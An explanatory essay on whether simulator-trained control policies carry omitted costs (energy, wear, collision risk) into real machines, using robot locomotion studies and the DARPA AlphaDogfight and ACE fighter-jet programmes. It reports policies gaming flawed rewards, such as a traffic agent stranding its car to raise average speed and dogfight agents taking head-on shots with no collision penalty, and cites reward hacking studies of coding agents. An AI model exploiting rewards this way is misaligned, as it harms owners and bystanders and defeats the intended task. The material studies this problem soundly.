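# Testing whether simulation-trained policies carry the simulator's missing costs into reality

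## What is a missing cost, and how does it differ from wrong physics?

Engineers often train the software that controls robots, aircraft and vehicles inside a simulator, a program that computes how a system would behave over time. Simulated crashes break nothing, and one computer can run thousands of simulated machines at once. But training can only account for what the simulator's designers included. A missing cost is a harm or expense that the real world imposes but the simulator's score does not count, such as burned fuel, worn gears, a strained airframe or an injured bystander. Because training only works to raise the score, the resulting software may do nothing to limit these harms and expenses. Whether it behaves the same way when it controls a real machine is a separate question, and harder to establish.

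A four-legged robot learning to walk is controlled by a policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses (joint angles, tilt, foot contact) into its next action (a target position for each joint). The policy is usually a neural network. After every step, the training environment returns a number called the reward. Reinforcement learning, the usual training method, runs the policy repeatedly and adjusts it toward actions that raised the total reward. In symbols, it searches for the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less.

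Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained a robot called Minitaur with a reward that fits on one line:

reward per step = distance moved forward − w × energy used

They estimated energy from motor torque and motor speed, and set the weight w to 0.008. Charging a policy for a cost means subtracting that cost from the reward in this way. If w were zero, the reward would depend only on speed, and energy would be a missing cost. In sim-to-real transfer, the step after training, the engineers load the policy onto a physical robot and run it.

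### The dynamics gap and the objective gap

No simulator matches the world exactly. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, list friction, air resistance, changing light and sensor delay among the things that idealised simulators leave out. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities that are easy to mix up here. The reality gap lies between two worlds. It measures how far the simulated and the real environment diverge in what happens after the same action in the same state, and in what the sensors then report. The performance gap belongs to a particular policy, and is the difference between its return in simulation and its return in reality:

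performance gap = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

A crude simulator can still produce a policy with a small performance gap, if the policy tolerates the differences.

Both returns in that formula use the same reward, so the performance gap doesn't measure a cost that the reward leaves out. Suppose the speed-only robot runs exactly as fast on a real floor as it did in simulation. Its performance gap is zero even if it drains its battery at twice the necessary rate, because energy appears in neither return.

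*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a monograph on machines that act in the physical world, divides a simulated dataset more finely, into four parts: how the world responds, what the sensors show, which situations occur, and what counts as success. Each part can differ from reality.

| Gap | What differs | Typical symptom | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The response to an action | Overshoot, unexpected slipping or jamming | Replay identical commands in simulation and on hardware |
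| Observation | The sensor readings | A correct plan carried out at the wrong place or time | Compare sensor streams for matched states; measure delay |
| Distribution | The starting states and tasks | Failures that cluster on unfamiliar objects or layouts | Break results down by condition |
| Objective | The criterion of success | Simulated successes that fail in reality | Audit the criterion against physical outcomes |

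"Wrong physics" is a dynamics gap, while a missing cost is an objective gap, though it doesn't fit the symptom listed for that gap well. *Physical AI* gives the example of a part that reaches the right depth in a socket, and so counts as inserted, but would not hold in a real fixture. A robot trained only for speed may not fail at anything. It can reach the far wall in both the simulator and the real building, and its excess power use would show only on a power meter.

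More accurate physics does not fix a missing cost. Even if the walking robot's simulator reproduced legs, floor and battery perfectly, training with w at zero would still not penalise energy use. Domain randomization, a standard defence against wrong physics, does not help either. It trains one policy across many variants of the simulator, with different masses, friction or motor strengths, and maximises the average return, which still omits energy if every variant does. Very broad variation tends to produce cautious policies, and a cautious gait might happen to use little energy, but the method does not guarantee it.

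The reverse case, in which the objective is right but the physics is wrong, has its own research literature. *SPiDR* (2025) and *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) both deal with policies trained with a penalty or limit on a cost such as collisions. In this work, the simulator and reality share one cost function, but the designers do not know the real dynamics. A policy can then stay within its limit in simulation and exceed it on the real machine because the simulator's predictions were too optimistic.

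Some omissions are both wrong physics and missing costs. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulators rarely model batteries, although a real battery's voltage drops under load and weakens the motors. The same command then produces less torque than in simulation, which is a dynamics gap. The energy drained is also a missing cost, because the reward doesn't subtract it. A team that corrects the torque error may never notice that the reward still ignores energy use.

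### Three kinds of missing cost

An *unmodelled cost* depends on a quantity that the simulator does not compute. Wear is the usual example, since few simulators track how joints loosen with use. Motor temperature is another. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) had to build a thermal model of their robot and add it to the simulator Isaac Gym before they could penalise overheating.

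An *unscored cost* is one that the simulator computes but the reward leaves out. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2023) describes a competition of simulated F-16 dogfights sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The policy observes its aircraft's fuel load, position and speed, but the environment's own reward counts only damage to the opponent. A policy could therefore burn fuel without losing any reward.

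A *cost outside the episode* arises after the simulated run has ended, or falls on someone who was never in it. Those dogfights last at most 300 seconds, so any loss of airframe life from hard turns would show up only after the run. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example of a cost to other people, in which a city monitors traffic speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

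The kinds can overlap. Fuel, for example, is unscored during the dogfight, and a real pilot would also need some of it afterwards to get home. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because some are much harder to fix than others. An unscored cost needs one more term in the reward. An unmodelled cost requires building a model of the missing quantity and checking it against measurements. A cost outside the episode requires longer runs, or a way to predict the later cost from a short run.

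Older terms cover some missing costs. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) uses "negative side effects" for the undesirable consequences that follow when a system acts on a model that ignores parts of its environment. This is the nearest established term, but it is broader because it covers any incomplete model, not just a training simulator. Pan and colleagues sort faulty rewards into misweighting (the right concerns in the wrong proportions), ontological errors (a different measure replaces the intended one, such as average speed for commuting time) and errors of scope (the reward covers too small an area or too short a time). A cost outside the episode is an error of scope. An unscored cost looks like misweighting with a weight of zero, although Pan and colleagues classify their own example, a simulated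 pandemic policy that ignores political cost, as an ontological error. Their scheme has no category for unmodelled costs. They graded every policy against a "true reward" that the simulation could compute, so their results could not have shown a cost that the simulation couldn't compute.

### What can happen after transfer

Training a legged robot on speed alone can produce a fast but wasteful gait. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated quadruped with a reward that normally penalized energy use. When they removed that penalty, all the resulting policies made the robot tap its feet at high frequency.

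On a real robot, such a gait might fail. Most simulators treat a motor as if it delivered torque the instant a command arrives, but real motors lag, so a gait that depends on very fast tapping could make the robot fall. The gait might instead work, but use extra electricity and wear the joints at the owner's expense. Or a limit on the real system might block it. Motor drivers cap current and voltage, operators set up virtual walls, and the Unitree Go2 quadruped that Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) used in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C. Carry-over refers only to the second case, in which the behaviour works and incurs the cost.

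Fu and colleagues wrote that the tapping could burn out a robot's motors and that it would not transfer to real hardware. These predictions differ, because a gait has to transfer to real hardware before it can burn out the motors there. A gait that falls over at the first step would not run long enough to do that damage. Fu and colleagues report the tapping only in simulation, so we don't know which prediction is correct.

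*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) did not test one of its policies on the real robot because the policy's aggressive motions might have caused damage. This caution is sensible, but it reduces the available evidence, because behaviours with a large missing cost are likely to be the ones nobody wants to try on expensive equipment.

The outcomes can also follow one another in a single run. Ségas and colleagues' baseline policy walked a real Go2 under a 5 kg load for 19 minutes, and the robot heated up until it reached its thermal limit and stopped.

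### Carry-over as a quantity

Write C_real(π) for the real-world cost of running policy π on a given task. Train one policy without the charge and another in the same way with the charge included. Then, all else equal,

carry-over = C_real(policy trained without the charge) − C_real(policy trained with it)

The subtraction is needed because a real robot can use a lot of energy for several reasons. Imagine that a robot trained only for speed uses 200 joules per metre on a real floor. A second robot, trained the same way but with an energy penalty, uses 150, although the simulator predicted 120. Of the first robot's 200 joules, 120 are what the simulator predicted even with the penalty, 30 come from the simulator's error about the second robot, and 50 are carry-over. Someone who measured only the first robot could not tell whether its energy use came from a reward that omits energy, a poor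 motor model, or a task that takes a lot of energy however it is done.

Measurements show both of the innocent explanations at work. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* reports squared motor torque, a rough stand-in for energy loss, for policies walking in simulation and on hardware. Torques were higher on the real robot, but it could produce more torque than the policies had met in training, so a missing cost isn't needed to explain the rise. Policies trained on different versions of the walking task differed at low speed but converged to similar values per metre at high speed, so some of the torque is due to moving fast.

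The formula also separates three claims. The first is that a simulator omits a cost, which can be shown by reading the reward function. The second is that a policy exploits the omission. Showing this takes a comparison inside the simulator, where a policy trained without the cost should incur more of it than one trained with it. If the simulator doesn't model the relevant quantity, someone must add it first. The third is that the behaviour persists in the real world, which takes the same comparison there. The foot-tapping gait is evidence of exploitation but not of carry-over.

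Holding all else equal is difficult. The result depends on the weight of the energy penalty, so a figure for carry-over means little without that weight. The task must also be held fixed, because a robot penalized for using energy can save it by slowing down or not moving. Early in training, the energy-penalized robot of Fu and colleagues first learned to stand still. Policies therefore have to be compared at the same real speed, which is hard to achieve on hardware. *ECO* (2026) compared an energy-constrained walking policy with two other controllers on a small humanoid, and measured motor power about 2.3 times lower than with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The hardware followed speed commands less accurately than the simulation had, so the researchers selected stretches of data at similar but not identical speeds.

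Other hardware comparisons come close to the definition but don't meet it. *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* (2026) reports that a real Go2 used 20,681 joules under a baseline policy and 14,596 under one trained with an extra reward term, on identical speed commands, averaged over two runs each. The extra term was a reward related to the robot's dynamics, not a penalty on energy use. Ségas and colleagues measured 244 watts for their baseline and 142 watts for a policy penalized in training for predicted heat, at the same commanded speed and load. The 102-watt difference doesn't establish carry-over of a missing cost, because the baseline's reward already penalized energy use through a term on joint power. That term was one of three in the baseline's reward that the second policy's reward lacked.

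## Why does training push a policy toward costs it is not charged for?

If a walking robot's reward leaves out energy use, the policy isn't penalised for wasting energy, but it isn't rewarded for the waste itself either. Training pushes the policy toward waste if waste raises the score, for example because a faster gait needs more power. If the extra power brought no extra speed, the reward would favour neither the wasteful gait nor the efficient one.

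A policy can often raise its score by incurring costs the simulator omits, because keeping those costs low competes with what the reward counts for the same limited resources. Simulators also contain errors, and choosing the highest-scoring policy tends to favour one whose score those errors inflate.

### Competition for the same resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a person who cares about L attributes of the world but can tell a robot about only J of them. The person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute of the state s, so a missing cost enters the model as a good that runs down, such as remaining airframe life instead of wear, or spare battery charge instead of energy use. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot receives a stand-in objective,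 or proxy, that rises with each of the J mentioned attributes and does not depend on the rest. It then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can get.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about C. Under that assumption, all the attributes share one budget, so at the limit the robot can raise one only by lowering another.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. Suppose one of these attributes ended above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final. The argument holds however much the person values the omitted attribute.

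Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total utility of 20. If the system instead optimizes a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, those two end at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. If the system starts with high diversity and well-being, utility rises for a while under this proxy, then levels off and falls.

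An attribute's floor may be tolerable, so reaching it is not always a disaster. The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing the proxy must eventually push utility below any given level. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact for every u.) Diminishing returns can produce this, since each further unit of a scored attribute then adds less utility but requires no less sacrifice. The second is that the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough for real damage to occur before the robot reaches it.

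For simulator-trained policies, I would read this result as showing which way training pushes a policy, but not how far. Not everything competes with what training rewards. For example, moving faster drains a robot's battery but doesn't affect its paint. Training also usually stops well short of the best possible score.

### An illustrative example: load factor

An invented example shows what the trade can look like. Suppose the score in a simulated dogfight equals the load factor g, the force on the aircraft's structure as a multiple of its weight, up to a maximum of 9. Suppose wear is (g/9)⁴, and that the owner of the aircraft would put a weight of 4 on wear. Then

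true value = g − 4(g/9)⁴

A policy trained on the score alone pulls 9 g. With the charge included, the best policy pulls about 7.4 g, where the derivative 1 − 16g³/9⁴ is zero.

| Training | Load factor (= score) | Wear | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear not charged | 9.0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Wear charged | 7.4 | 0.46 | 5.57 |

Penalizing wear lowers the score by 17% and wear by 54%. Wear falls much more than the score because it rises steeply near the top of the g range. Going from 8 g to 9 g raises the score by 12.5% and wear by 60%. Without the penalty, training still favours going to 9 g, because doing so raises the score and the added wear subtracts nothing from it. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real fighter aircraft.

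### Why the best policy in a simulator is overrated

Now suppose the reward includes every cost, but the simulator is slightly wrong. An engineer compares ten policies, each worth 10 points in reality. The simulator scores each one a point too high or too low, with equal chance and independently of the others. These errors average out to zero for any single policy, but the engineer picks the highest scorer. That policy scores 11, a point more than it is worth, unless all ten errors are low, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening.

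Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimization bias. Let ξ stand for the physical parameters of one simulated world, such as masses and friction, and let J(θ, ξ) be the return there of a policy with parameters θ. The policy's quality is its average over all worlds, J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)]. Training can use only n sampled worlds, so it maximizes an estimate:

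Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ)

For a policy fixed in advance, this estimate is right on average. But training chooses the policy after drawing the sample. Whatever policy θ′ one names, the best score in the sample is at least as high as the score of θ′:

max Ĵₙ(θ) ≥ Ĵₙ(θ′)

Averaging both sides over all possible samples gives E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ J(θ′). That holds for every θ′, including the truly best one, and therefore

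bias = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

The chosen policy cannot really be better than max J(θ), so on average its simulated score overstates its quality by at least this bias.

Muratore and colleagues also show that the bias shrinks, in expectation, as the number of sampled worlds grows. They illustrate the bias with a person in a catapult on either Mars or Venus, who must set the spring to keep the flight as low as possible without knowing which planet they are on. With 30 sampled worlds, the bias was about 0.9 metres of height. On two laboratory rigs, a tilting plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole, policies trained across many simulated worlds mostly worked on the real hardware without further training.

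The derivation assumes that reality comes from the same distribution as the simulated worlds, and *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) includes this assumption in its definition of the bias. But real simulators also have errors that none of the sampled variants cover. The same review describes a 2010 hypothesis by Koos and colleagues that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena the simulator models poorly. If that is right, errors in a policy's favour are larger than chance would suggest, and training finds them more reliably.

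How does this bear on missing costs? Write the real value of a policy as V(θ) = J(θ) − wC(θ), where C is the missing cost and w its true weight. For the chosen policy θ̂,

Ĵₙ(θ̂) − V(θ̂) = [Ĵₙ(θ̂) − J(θ̂)] + wC(θ̂)

Adding more simulated worlds shrinks the bracket, which contains the selected errors, but the last term remains. In the load-factor example, a perfect simulator would reduce the bracket to zero and still leave 4 of the 9 points of overstatement.

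### What happens as agents grow more capable

A more capable agent can search more policies, which should make both problems worse. Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022 with nine faulty rewards in four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on each faulty reward and graded them on the intended one. They repeated this with networks of different sizes, the largest being a hundred to ten thousand times the size of the smallest, depending on the task. Five of the faulty rewards lowered the intended reward, and the other four did no harm. For four of the five harmful rewards, the drop came suddenly at a particular network size.

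One of the sudden drops occurred in traffic control, where the faulty reward measured average speed, but the goal was short commutes. Small networks merged their car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks left the car stopped on the ramp, which kept average speed high but stranded the passengers.

Two of the nine rewards left out a cost entirely, so they are the closest match to an unscored cost. The pandemic reward omitted political cost. The larger policies imposed restrictions before the public could see signs of infection, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low but would likely cause public unrest. The insulin reward counted medical risk but not the price of treatment. Larger policies reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and at $0.32 a unit the extra insulin cost more than the $1,350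 emergency visits it prevented. Whether that counts as harm depends on the patient, since someone who can easily afford insulin might prefer the larger policy.

Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. In traffic control, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the faulty reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, longer training on a reward that penalized jerky movement too lightly first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Pan and colleagues' summary lists that underweighted penalty as harmless, so a reward that looks safe as networks grow may not be safe with longer training.

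Later work has complicated the link with capability. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden results was smaller for stronger models, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' trend, but it never reached zero. The worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports no such improvement with scale, as models of up to 14 billion parameters kept exploiting flawed rewards.

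The difference is probably due in part to the information each agent gets. A coding agent receives a written specification, and a stronger model can better infer from it what the user wants. A flight or walking policy trained from scratch has only the reward, so extra capacity can only help it increase that reward. Pan and colleagues' experiments are still the closer match for such policies, but four of the nine cases were harmless, which is too many to treat the pattern as a general law.

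*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based objective produces catastrophic results, while random or simple behaviour stays safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields something useful, but the right amount is hard to find. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule that stops training before the true reward can start to fall. The rule worked in every case, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

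### A reward can pass a check and still mislead

In the load-factor example, checking the reward against reality on ordinary behaviour would not catch the omission. At a gentle 3 g, the omitted penalty is 0.05 points against a score of 3, which is easy to dismiss as noise. At 9 g it is 4 points against a score of 9. The score and the true value rise together up to 7.4 g, after which the true value falls while the score keeps rising.

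*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for rewards learned from data. It compares the reward model's average error on the data with regret, which is how far the resulting policy falls short of the best available one. A low enough error guarantees low regret, but no fixed level of error is low enough for every realistic data distribution. The main cause is that optimization moves the policy away from the behaviour in the data and towards behaviour for which nobody checked the reward.

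Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found the same pattern in three of Pan and colleagues' tasks. The faulty reward tracked the true one under an ordinary starting policy, but optimizing the faulty reward broke that correlation and left the true reward lower than under the starting policy. They propose penalizing a policy for reaching situations and taking actions that are rare under the starting policy, and they prove a lower bound on how much the true reward then improves. The right size for the penalty depends on how closely the two rewards correlate, which a designer who doesn't know the missing cost can only guess. Fluri and colleagues show that penalties of this general kind do not rule out high regret.

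*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) kept the faulty rewards and learned a correction from preferences between pairs of runs. This took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, the preferences came from a formula rather than from people watching the runs. A person judging a simulated flight would not see the wear unless the screen showed it.

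### Reading the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers write a reward with particular environments in mind. In its example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target while preferring dirt to grass, and tests the reward on maps that contain only those terrains. The real world also contains lava, and a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive straight through it.

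Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and only for the environment the designer had in mind. On a map without lava, any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour, so the written reward is no evidence about lava at all. In symbols, a path ξ earns wᵀφ(ξ), where φ counts features such as steps on grass and w holds their weights. If the true weights are w* and the training environment is M, the designer writes the weights w̃ with probability

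P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w*ᵀφ(ξ)])

The expectation is over the paths a robot takes in M when it optimizes w̃, and β measures how well the designer chooses w̃. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over the true weights. The robot samples weights from it and plans for the worst of them.

On test maps with 5% lava, robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took their reward function literally. The advantage shrank when the robot identified terrain with a classifier that had not been trained on lava and could mistake it for the target. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good.

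The method suits a cost that never arose in training, but it can mislead when the cost did arise and the designer left it out of the reward. The formula assumes that the written reward produces nearly the best behaviour in the training environment, so if something varied there and the reward doesn't penalize it, that counts as evidence that the designer doesn't mind it. For example, a designer with a weight of 4 on wear who wrote only "maximize g" got a true value of 5.00 when 5.57 was available. The formula therefore wrongly assigns that designer a lower probability than one who is indifferent to wear. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly object that the assumption of near-optimal behaviour does not hold in Pan and colleagues' tasks. The method also cannot express uncertainty about an unmodelled cost, such as motor temperature, if no feature registers it, because that cost has no weight.

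### When an omission does no harm

An omission is harmless if the cost does not trade off against the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a strict version of this. If the robot holds every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the proxy scores the remaining ones correctly, each gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to enforce without a list of what the proxy omits. Even without a trade-off, the cost may not be low, because training pushes it neither up nor down. A small penalty might have reduced it without lowering the reward.

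A missing cost can also be too small to change the best policy. In the load-factor example, if the owner's weight on wear were 2.25 or less, the best policy would pull 9 g whether or not it was charged for wear.

Something else may already limit an unpenalized effect such as wear or heat. If the simulated aircraft had a limiter at 7 g, both policies would pull exactly 7 g, and leaving out wear would change nothing. A penalty on a related quantity can also help, as when penalizing energy use discourages gaits that heat the motors, but the two quantities have to rise and fall together closely. Ségas and colleagues' baseline policy reached the robot's thermal limit despite its penalty on joint power. A motor that holds up a load without turning does no mechanical work, but it still draws current and gets hot.

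## Did fighter-jet AI trained without structural limits fly that way in a real aircraft?

Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme that began in 2019, trained policies in simulated dogfights and later put policies in control of a real F-16. The early simulations had no rules against overstressing the aircraft. Engineers added such rules before live flying, so nobody found out whether a policy trained without them would have overstressed a real jet. In real flight, some policies did close too aggressively on an opponent, and one, in a later project, pushed its crew into negative g, though the evidence for both is thin.

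### The simulated dogfight

ACE started with the AlphaDogfight Trials, the contest between simulated F-16s in which the built-in reward counted only damage to the opponent. Eight teams entered, and the finals took place in August 2020. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the simulator in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built it around JSBSim, an open-source flight model. Each policy controlled the simulated stick, rudder and throttle, and could change its commands 50 times a second.

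The simulator did not model bullets. As Pope and colleagues explain, an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent sat inside a weapon zone, which ran from 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of the nose within a 2-degree cone. At a distance of d feet inside that zone,

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

The rate was therefore 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, and the fight was a draw if neither happened within 300 seconds. Both policies received the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, with no sensor noise.

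The simulator tracked several quantities that the reward ignored, including fuel and acceleration. The display that DeMay and colleagues built for human pilots showed the load factor in g, so the load on the airframe was an unscored cost. If the simulator followed common practice, the damage such a load might do was an unmodelled cost. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) lists a rigid body among the usual assumptions of F-16 flight models, and a rigid body cannot bend or crack.

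Collisions were also missing, since Pope and colleagues don't include hitting the other aircraft in their list of ways a fight could end. The simulator already computed the distance between the two jets at every step, so a collision penalty would have needed only one more term.

### How head-on attacks arose

Lockheed Martin's entry, PHANG-MAN, shows how much can depend on a single term in the reward. It combined three policies that flew the aircraft with a fourth that chose between them ten times a second. The "control zone" policy maneuvered to stay behind the opponent, where the opponent could do little to shake it off. The other two were "shooters", trained to find opportunities to fire the gun.

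The difference lay mainly in how their rewards treated two angles. The track angle measures how far the aircraft's nose is from pointing at the opponent. The adverse angle measures how far the aircraft is from sitting directly behind the opponent's tail, so it is 0 degrees from astern and 180 degrees from straight ahead. Divide each by 180 and call the results t and a. The control zone policy then received

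position reward = (t − 2) · S(a) − t + 1

where S(a) is a smooth switch, close to 0 behind the opponent and close to 1 in front of it. An aircraft pointing at its opponent from directly behind has t = 0 and S ≈ 0, and scores +1. An aircraft pointing at its opponent from straight ahead has t = 0 and S ≈ 1, and scores −1.

For the shooters, Lockheed's engineers replaced this term with −t^(4/9), which does not depend on the adverse angle. Both positions then scored zero, so the tail chase lost its two-point advantage. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

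The experiment was confounded because the shooters' reward also lacked two terms about closing on the opponent, and their training runs all started with one aircraft already in the other's weapon zone. The shooters lost points in a head-on attack when the opponent had its own gun on them, but not for risking a collision. Even the control zone policy's penalty for getting too close applied only behind the opponent, because it was meant to prevent overshooting.

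The damage formula also rewarded close passes. With perfect aim and a constant closing speed, the damage done while the distance shrinks from 3,000 feet to d is proportional to (3000 − d)². A policy that broke off at 1,000 feet would do 36% less damage than one that continued to 500 feet, and one that broke off at 2,000 feet would do 84% less. Because keeping a safe distance lowered the score and was not itself scored, training could be expected to sacrifice it.

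By contrast, Lockheed's engineers did penalize low altitude. Every policy lost up to four points a step near the 1,000-foot floor. The version of PHANG-MAN that went to the finals flew 300 evaluation fights beforehand and never lost one by hitting the floor. Another version, which had no altitude penalty in the policy that chose among the low-level ones, lost that way three times in 300. A later version with the penalty restored also lost three. Omitting the penalty probably made so little difference because the low-level policies had all learned to avoid the floor.

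### Heron's victory and a Navy pilot's reading

Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed in the final by 16 kills to 4. DeMay and colleagues credit its "aggressive and highly accurate forward gun attacks". Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, took 7% more shots than Heron's but from farther away, where they did less damage. Inside about 800 feet, PHANG-MAN tended to stop attacking and position itself for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking. PHANG-MAN usually did not survive the first exchange.

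PHANG-MAN's designers suspect that it held back because they had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten during training, which made a good position worth more than a quick shot. They had not trained it to avoid collisions. The contest favoured the agent that kept attacking at short range, and its rules had no collision penalty to offset that advantage.

Heron's agent then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5 to 0. Banger flew from a chair, wearing a virtual-reality headset. The agent won the first four fights quickly at the merge, when two fighters pass each other. In the fifth, Banger survived the early passes by manoeuvring hard out of the agent's plane of motion, but still lost.

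In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander counted 15 valid gun shots for the agent and none for Banger. Many of the agent's shots came from the forward quarter, where the two aircraft point at each other. Navy training rules forbid such shots because the risk of a mid-air collision is high, so most pilots never build the habit. The commander also considered them low-probability shots for a human, estimating that a pilot has about three seconds to track, judge and fire while avoiding the other aircraft.

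The agent's advantage here came from facing no penalty for collision risk and from knowing exactly where its opponent was. DeMay and colleagues call this perfect information unrealistic. A forward shot that depends on it might miss in a real fight, in which case the lack of a collision penalty would be only part of the problem.

The training rule also reflects peacetime priorities. A pilot at war might accept some risk of collision for a kill, so omitting that risk from a simulator is a worse mistake for some uses than for others. The rule clearly applies to test flights with people in both cockpits.

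The commander also commented on g-forces. In the last fight, both aircraft held a long turn at 9 g close to the floor. He had once sustained 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, and went home afterwards to take a nap. Banger felt no g-forces in the simulator, so he, like the software, could fly in a way that would have exhausted a pilot in a real aircraft.

The F-16 is designed to withstand 9 g, so the turn does not show that the agent would have broken an aircraft. A single turn at that load stays within the limit if the aircraft is in the right configuration, although repeated turns would use up airframe life.

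### What the engineers changed before live flight

In April 2024, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, told reporters that the simulations in which AI had consistently beaten human pilots lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*). The programme added those rules before live flying started. The Washington Times (2024) reported that a DARPA video from the same month included a similar admission that the winner of the 2020 match had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe.

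Hefron's remark establishes that the simulator had no structural limits, but not that the agents exploited their absence, though people sometimes retell it that way. He did not say that any agent had torn the wings off a simulated F-16, and the published accounts of the trials contain no load-factor records beyond the commander's remark about 9 g. It is reasonable to guess that the agents did exploit the omission, because more g means a tighter turn, which helps in a dogfight, and the invented load-factor example earlier showed why a policy with no penalty for wear would pull as hard as it could. Comparing agents trained in the simulator with and without the structural rules could easily test this guess. If ACE's developers made such a comparison, they have not published it.

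Testing whether the behaviour carries over to reality is harder still, because it would require flying a real aircraft with the policy trained without structural limits, which the programme had good reasons not to do.

The aircraft's safety system would also have interfered with such a test. The aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School had modified to imitate other aircraft. According to The Air Current, its "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said the team deliberately left the trips unchanged when it installed the AI, so every test counted as low risk, no more dangerous than flying an ordinary F-16.

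This protects the crew, but it hides what the policy would have done, because a policy that commanded a damaging manoeuvre would have control of the jet taken away before completing it. A record of the trips, showing which limits the agents approached and how often, would be the best available evidence of what their training had left out. The Air Force's public accounts of the flights do not include one.

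### The flights of 2022 and 2023

AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists four developers whose agents flew: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory. Both their opponents and their weapons were simulated. The X-62A allowed ACE to skip a planned intermediate stage with small-scale aircraft.

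Hefron said the team met no major problems but did find "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not specify. Small differences can greatly affect policies like these. In simulation, moving PHANG-MAN between two types of graphics processor changed its outputs by about a millionth, and after enough steps this sometimes turned a win into a loss. Lockheed's engineers had to round the policy's inputs and outputs to get consistent behaviour.

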